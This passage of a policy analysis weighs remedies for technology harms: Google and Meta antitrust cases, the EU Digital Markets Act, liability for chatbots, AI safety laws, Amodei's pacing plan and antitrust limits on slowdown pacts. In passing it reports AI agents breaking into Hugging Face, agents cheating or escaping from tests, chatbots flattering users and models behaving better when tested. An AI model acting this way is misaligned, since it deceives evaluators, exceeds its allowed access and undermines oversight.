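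The states want the appeals court to ban Google from paying to be the default. Without a ban, they argue, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (filing quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling altogether. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

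In the advertising case, Judge Brinkema ordered Google to open its technology to rivals but rejected a break-up. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department has not ruled out an appeal.

If these orders work, publishers may keep more of their advertising revenue, and rival search engines and chatbots may improve. But the orders would not make chatbots less likely to flatter their users or AI agents less likely to cheat.

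### Early results from Europe

Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to follow a list of rules, including some against favouring their own services. The rules apply even if no court has found that a company abused its position.

Its measured effects so far are mixed. Apple had to show iPhone users a choice of browsers, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reported that Firefox's daily iPhone users roughly doubled in Germany and France. Mozilla has an interest in publicising such figures, and Firefox started from a low base. Google had to stop linking its European search results directly to Google Maps. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* (2024), by Louis-Daniel Pape and Michelangelo Rossi, found that people then searched for Google Maps by name more often, with little sign of a gain for rival maps.

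The Act also requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with rival services that request it. Meta opened WhatsApp to two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025. Signal and Threema, two better-known services that advertise their privacy, had already declined to connect, partly because they could not guarantee the same protection for messages that left their systems. The requirement does not cover the feeds on Facebook and Instagram, where much of the alleged harm to teenagers occurs.

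Data sharing raises a similar privacy problem. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* that Google has appealed against an order under the Act to give rivals search data. Google complains that it would have to hand over people's search history "without sufficient anonymization". That argument serves Google's interests, but it has some basis, because someone's searches can identify them even without a name attached.

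### A simulated break-up of Facebook

A social network is useful because other people are on it, so breaking one up is risky. A network of 100 people has 4,950 possible pairs of friends. If a court splits it into two closed networks of 50, only 2,450 pairs remain. With interoperability, all 4,950 pairs could still communicate.

Benzell and Collis (2022), in *Regulating Digital Platform Monopolies*, tried to measure what such changes would be worth. In 57,195 online surveys of American internet users in the summer of 2019, they asked, among other things, whether people would give up Facebook, or some of their friends on it, for a certain amount of money. They used the answers to estimate how much each of 12 groups, divided by age and sex, valued Facebook and contact with every other group. Women over 65, for example, particularly valued connections to men aged 18 to 24, who may often have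 been their grandsons.

The researchers then asked how much advertising Facebook would show if it cared only about current revenue. Their model suggested that it could add $2.38 billion a month to its existing $1.79 billion, but would lose 49% of its users. Since Facebook had not done this, they inferred that it valued a large user base for other reasons, such as selling future products or keeping rivals out. In simplified form, the company maximises

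$$(1-\tau)R + \lambda N$$

where *R* is advertising revenue, *τ* is the tax rate on it, *N* is the number of users and *λ* is the extra value Facebook places on each user. A tax makes advertising less rewarding and leaves the value of users unchanged, so Facebook shows fewer advertisements to attract more people.

The last two columns below show the change in total welfare, which combines the benefits to users, Facebook and the tax authorities. Only one of them counts the extra value that Facebook places on its users.

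| Simulated change | Benefit to users | Total welfare, with extra value | Total welfare, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% tax on advertising revenue | +1.3% | +1.1% | −1.3% |
| Perfect competition with interoperability | +6.6% | +4.8% | −7.0% |
| Split into two closed monopolies | −33.0% | −84.7% | −35.1% |
| Separation from Instagram, without more competition | −3.9% | −10.1% | −5.3% |
| Paying users all advertising revenue | +17.8% | +30.3% | +2.7% |

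Both break-ups simulated in *Evaluating Antitrust Remedies for Platform Monopolies* (Benzell and Chang, 2023) fail partly because of the researchers' assumptions. The first gives each new company a monopoly over half the population. For the second, the researchers assumed that 5% of people would lose interest in Facebook without its links to Instagram, a figure they called a guess. Neither simulation tests a break-up that produces real competition. The researchers therefore recommend combining any break-up with fair access for rivals, which the US government required when it broke up the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s.

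The benefits of the tax and of competition depend on the extra value, which is suspiciously large. It is about $207 per user a month (the gap between the last two columns divided by the change in the number of users), compared with less than $12 in advertising revenue. Facebook may have limited its advertising for reasons that the model leaves out. Without the extra value, competition reduces total welfare, because the company loses $1.8 billion a month in advertising revenue while users gain only about $0.8 billion.

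A greater problem for assessing harm to users is that the model counts reluctance to leave Facebook as a benefit of Facebook. Bursztyn and colleagues found that the average TikTok user would want money to leave TikTok by themselves but would pay for everyone to leave. If many Facebook users felt the same way, some of what the break-up simulations count as lost welfare would be relief. The model also excludes political manipulation and false news. Its most reliable lesson is the fairly narrow one that a break-up can make people worse off by cutting them off from their friends.

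### Would more platforms make content safer?

Many legal scholars doubt that antitrust can fix what people see online. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that conservatives in the United States often accuse platforms of removing too much, while progressives accuse them of removing too little. No single policy can satisfy both, however many platforms compete. The essay also argues that breaking up a large platform would give people who want to post vile material more places to do it. This is consistent with Buchanan's result that competition can increase the output of a harmful product.

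The argument about disagreement is much weaker for child safety. Few people on either side want strangers to proposition 13-year-olds, so a platform could attract families by preventing it. Rosenquist and colleagues expect competition to produce such a platform. Their case is strongest where parents can tell which apps are safer and children can switch without losing their friends. Interoperability is supposed to make that kind of switching possible.

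But interoperability could also weaken a careful platform's protections. If Instagram had to accept messages from every rival service, a man it had banned for approaching children could contact them from a service with looser rules. A regulator could let platforms block outside accounts from contacting minors, though that would make it harder for teenagers to leave, because they could lose contact with friends who stayed.

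### How Meta's decisions about teenagers might have changed

One way to assess these remedies is to consider how Meta's child-safety record might have differed if the company had adopted one share, one vote by 2019, or if regulators had blocked its purchase of Instagram in 2012. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so every judgement in the table is an inference.

| Meta's decision | With one share, one vote | With Instagram independent |
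|---|---|---|
| Not making teenagers' accounts private by default, 2019 | Probably the same | Probably the same |
| Lifting the ban on cosmetic surgery filters, 2020 | Perhaps different | More likely to be different |
| Not promptly adding staff for users' well-being, 2021 | Perhaps a faster answer | Unclear |
| Refusing parents an off switch for chatbots, 2024 | Perhaps different | Unclear |

Meta's growth team expected private accounts to reduce the number of teenagers using Instagram. Ordinary investors would have disliked that as much as Zuckerberg did, and an independent Instagram would have had no Facebook revenue to offset the loss. It would also have competed with Snapchat and, later, TikTok for the same teenagers.

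The filters are different because staff had proposed the safeguard and Zuckerberg personally overruled them. He would have had no say at an independent Instagram, although its chief executive might have agreed with him about free expression. Equal votes would have had a less certain effect. Zuckerberg would probably have remained in charge of Meta, since most of the other shareholders' votes seem to have supported his re-election as a director in 2026, but he might have been more cautious if the board could have dismissed him.

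If Instagram had been independent, it could have had more safety staff or fewer. Kevin Systrom, one of Instagram's founders, testified in the FTC's case in 2025 that Zuckerberg had given Instagram too few resources because he saw it as a threat to Facebook. An independent Instagram could have set its own priorities, but it would have had to build or buy systems for detecting abuse instead of sharing them with Facebook. It might never have offered AI companions, or might have rushed them out to keep up with Snapchat.

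Stronger liability for directors might have affected more of these decisions than either structural change. Meta's executives had received warnings about several of these risks from the company's own surveys and safety staff. Directors who expected to pay part of any damages themselves would have had good reason to insist on seeing such warnings. That incentive would still have depended on a law that made ignoring the warnings costly to the company.

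## Remedies that regulate conduct and the technology

A law that makes a harmful practice expensive applies equally to Zuckerberg, OpenAI's foundation and a start-up with three employees. Lawmakers can pass it without deciding whether the founder, the monopoly or the model is to blame. But they must either describe the practice in advance or let juries judge it afterwards, and both are hard to do well when the products change every few months.

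### How plaintiffs got past Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. If a stranger's video encourages a girl to starve herself, her family can sue the stranger but usually not Instagram. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) explains that lawyers in the Los Angeles case avoided this protection by challenging how the companies had built their platforms.

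In November 2025, before the trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl distinguished features for publishing content, which Section 230 might protect, from features such as the timing of notifications, according to the Cobb County Courier. After the verdict she refused to order a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, and that Kuhl found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content the plaintiff saw there. Kuhl also rejected a free-speech defence, according to Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

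The idea comes from the law on dangerous products. In California a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits, as Daily Journal's *Beyond the warning label* explains. The Los Angeles jury decided a negligence claim, so it also had to find that the companies had been careless.

Separating design from content is hard. An endless feed keeps a teenager awake only if the posts interest them, so the design does its damage partly through what other people post. Federal appeals courts disagree about recommendation algorithms for much the same reason. In 2024 one court let a mother sue TikTok after its algorithm showed her ten-year-old daughter a video of a choking "challenge" and the girl died attempting it. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. In 2025 another court rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm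 had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina.

Meta and Google have said they will appeal against the Los Angeles verdict. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* says that a jury verdict sets no precedent, and that roughly 1,600 similar cases are pending in California. An appeals court ruling could greatly strengthen most of those cases or leave them with little chance of success.

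### When the chatbot wrote the words

Section 230 protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provided. A chatbot generates its own answers, so its developer has a weaker claim to that protection. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said it does not apply to chatbots.

The leading case is the one Sewell Setzer's mother brought against Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed claims about the app's design to proceed, and declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that decision. The Raine family's case against OpenAI, which also alleges defective design, has not reached a jury. Product Law Perspective (2026) describes it as an open question whether the theory from the social media verdict will extend to other software.

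Claims over false statements have been less successful. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case over ChatGPT output, generated for a journalist, that falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users that the model makes mistakes. Such a general warning would presumably count for less if the user were a suicidal 16-year-old.

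The EU is making such claims easier. Its new product liability rules expressly cover software, including AI, and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not show that the company was careless. The harm can include a medically recognised psychological injury.

Liability has a clear advantage over competition as a remedy because people who are not a developer's customers can use it. A developer that expects them to sue has a reason to protect them even if its customers do not care. But the victim of a fraud would struggle to prove that the developer, rather than the fraudster, was responsible, and a small company may be unable to pay damages. Lawmakers could require AI companies to carry insurance, as they do for drivers, though insurers have little experience from which to price the risk.

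### What the AI laws require

The EU AI Act sorts most uses of AI by risk and adds separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations pose "systemic risk", so their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 and can order them to withdraw a model.

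Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were supposed to start at the same time. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The same deal added a ban on AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

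| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main size threshold | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million of annual revenue | Similar to California's |
| Duties about company conduct | Serious incident reports; protection for whistleblowers | Published safety plan; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; protection for whistleblowers | Published safety plan; incident reports within 72 hours |
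| Duties about the model | Testing, reduction of serious risks, security | Risk assessments against thresholds the company sets | Risk assessments against thresholds the company sets |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

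The conduct duties are most useful if the governance explanation is right. Whistleblower protection, for example, helps employees get information out of a company whose leader nobody can dismiss. But SB 53's protection mainly covers staff who work on safety and warn of catastrophic danger, so it would give little help to a Meta employee who objected to romantic chatbots for children.

Legal duties concerning the model make more sense if the technology is at fault. The American laws that impose such duties are weak, because a company can easily comply by setting itself lax thresholds. Under SB 53, OpenAI may not have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody was injured and most of the law's incident categories require injury or a catastrophe.

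A fine of 3 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue would be about $6 billion, whereas a $1 million fine would equal roughly three minutes of that revenue. The smaller fine would deter a large company only if the publicity also hurt it.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, criticize the European approach for borrowing from product safety law and paying too little attention to who controls the infrastructure behind AI. That is a fair description of the AI Act, although the Digital Markets Act does deal with dominant platforms.

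These laws barely address the harms that have produced the most lawsuits, but another California law, SB 243, does. Since January 2026 it has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, to remind minors to take breaks and to take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law covers companies of any size, from Meta to the smallest start-up, which is an advantage because Character.AI was small.

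The federal government could still override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress could override them. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the leading federal proposal, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, but leave state child-safety laws in place.

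### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's draft bill

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei set out what he thinks a federal law should contain. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, but calls for developers to slow down enough to be careful. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the main elements of the proposal. Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would test it. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a release, or even a training run, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

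The most unusual element is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successor. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put it at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has begun with 14 days. If a developer needs 120 days to build each new model with help from the last one, it could build three in a year. A 14-day wait would reduce that only to 2.7, while a 90-day wait would reduce it to 1.7. The effect would be smaller if the previous generation could do much of the research during the wait.

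Amodei wants a law because of market pressure. Even if most companies are careful, he wrote, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Yet this pressure has not prevented every delay. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, notes that OpenAI disclosed a pause in September. Both delays were short, and neither company gave up its place among the leading developers.

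Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The draft was much more cautious about government power. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim adds that the court would give no special weight to the judgement of the department or the evaluators, and it would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer.

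Another weakness was that evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developers they evaluated. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price.

Good evidence for this worry comes from a different industry. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Checking an AI model is harder than measuring pollution, but who hires the auditor should matter there too.

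Hashim thought the draft showed that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more afraid that a hostile government would use the rules against it, which is a reasonable fear for a company in its position. Either way, founders who say they need control to put safety first had approved, or at least tolerated, a bill that many safety advocates found too weak. Anthropic promised to revise the wording that would override state laws. In his November plan, Amodei went further and called for licensed testers and a federal law that in most areas sets minimum standards that states can exceed. According to Parekh, he also said that compliance should not shield companies from lawsuits.

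### Who can afford the rules

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry shapes to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large developers can absorb fixed costs that would overwhelm businesses making small custom models. Just Security published an earlier essay with a similar suspicion, that the largest companies want rules partly to raise their competitors' costs.

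A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.04% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million spends 40%.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% and tended to drop the smaller ones. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising.

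Size thresholds are the usual answer. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would escape most of SB 53, and a company at the $500 million threshold would spend 4% of its revenue on the same $20 million of compliance. Sacks's objection is weak against rules like those in a California bill introduced in December 2026, which sets an even higher threshold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that its limits would apply only to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Those developers could devote only a set share of their computing power to frontier research, and would have to wait before using a new model for it.

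Thresholds create a different problem, because small developers can also do harm. DeepSeek's cheap rival to GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the European and American thresholds. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls as fast as Goldstein and Salib estimate for cost, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about an eighth of that in two years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss it. Lawmakers can lower the threshold, or test what models can do instead of counting operations, but either change brings more small companies under the rules.

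### When slowing down together is illegal

Companies that fear a race could agree to improve their products more slowly, but such an agreement might well violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. The Act forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade.

In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to coordinate, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the executives' companies. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, which they say would give subscribers less for their money, but not to a company slowing down on its own. The executives' public statements of support fell far short of a binding deal, but they made the plaintiffs'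 work easier. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint includes Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. There are also reasons to distrust such arguments. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint project on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting the accusation was true.

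Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an exemption at the same time. Supporters of tougher competition policy usually disagree with Ferguson, but they agree with him here. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, present the request as a ruse.

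Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption for safety cooperation but thought guidance would help, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. The lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues that existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Under that law, companies could probably share a method for containing agents but not agree on a release date.

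A legal waiting period would avoid most of this conflict. Each company would follow the same rule without having to agree with the others, and they could still compete within it. Companies may also lobby for such a law without breaking competition law. The law would be better than an exemption, which would let the companies decide how much competition the public should give up.

### Schneier's objection

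Schneier and Sanders would not prioritise any of this. They argue that pausing research, blocking data centres and having the government screen models all treat AI as a technical problem and do not address the economic system that steers it. They think China's success with open-weight models shows that pledges to scale back are futile. Besides stronger antitrust enforcement, they want governments to tax AI profits and redistribute the money, and to make companies pay for their energy and environmental costs.

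They are surely right that screening a model does little about lost jobs and unfairly shared profits, since a safe model could still replace a call centre's staff. But a tax on profits would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, and a publicly owned developer would need outside testers as much as OpenAI does. Their point about China is stronger against a national pause than against testing, because American users benefit from safer American models even if other countries build dangerous ones. Amodei's answer to the same problem is to restrict China's access to chips, which slows Chinese developers without necessarily making them more careful.

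### Remedies that can survive a wrong diagnosis

Lawmakers have to act before researchers agree on causes, so it helps to choose remedies that would do some good under any of the four explanations. In 2011, for example, Austria limited petrol stations to one price increase a day. If software keeps prices high by retaliating within minutes, a limit on how often sellers can change prices interferes with that retaliation, whoever owns the stations. Similarly, income support helps people who lose their jobs whether AI, interest rates or a founder's overhiring was responsible.

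The causes below are judgements about the balance of evidence, and every remedy has a cost or a gap.

| Harm | Likely causes | Remedy that would help even if the diagnosis is wrong | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use of social media by teenagers | Advertising revenue, and friends who all use the same app; owners affect how companies respond | The same time limits and overnight blocks on every large platform | Needs reliable age checks |
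| Dangerous or sexual chatbot conversations with minors | Permissive company rules in some cases, unreliable models in others | Safety duties that families can enforce in court | Proving that the chatbot caused the harm |
| Fake sexual images | Cheap image models, and companies that tolerate their misuse | A ban on the tools, with duties on the hosts and payment firms behind them | Operators can move abroad |
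| Use of personal data without real consent | Valuable data and few good alternatives | Consent before a company trains on the data | People often agree without reading |
| Flattery by chatbots | Common training methods, and users who like the result | Independent tests with published scores | Models may behave better when tested |
| Agents that cheat or escape from tests | The technology, made worse by haste | Evaluators the developer does not choose or pay, plus prompt incident reports | Skilled evaluators are scarce |
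| A disaster caused by a race between developers | Market pressure and models that are hard to control | A legal waiting period and government power to block training | Foreign developers may not comply |
| Cyberattacks using AI | Widely available models and neglected security | Security duties for software makers and important organisations | Slow and expensive |
| Higher prices set by software | Few sellers, fast software and shared data | Limits on pooling rivals' data and on how often prices can rise | May also make prices less responsive to costs |
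| Fewer jobs for young workers | Probably AI in part, but also weak hiring | Income support and training that do not depend on why the job disappeared | Cost to taxpayers |
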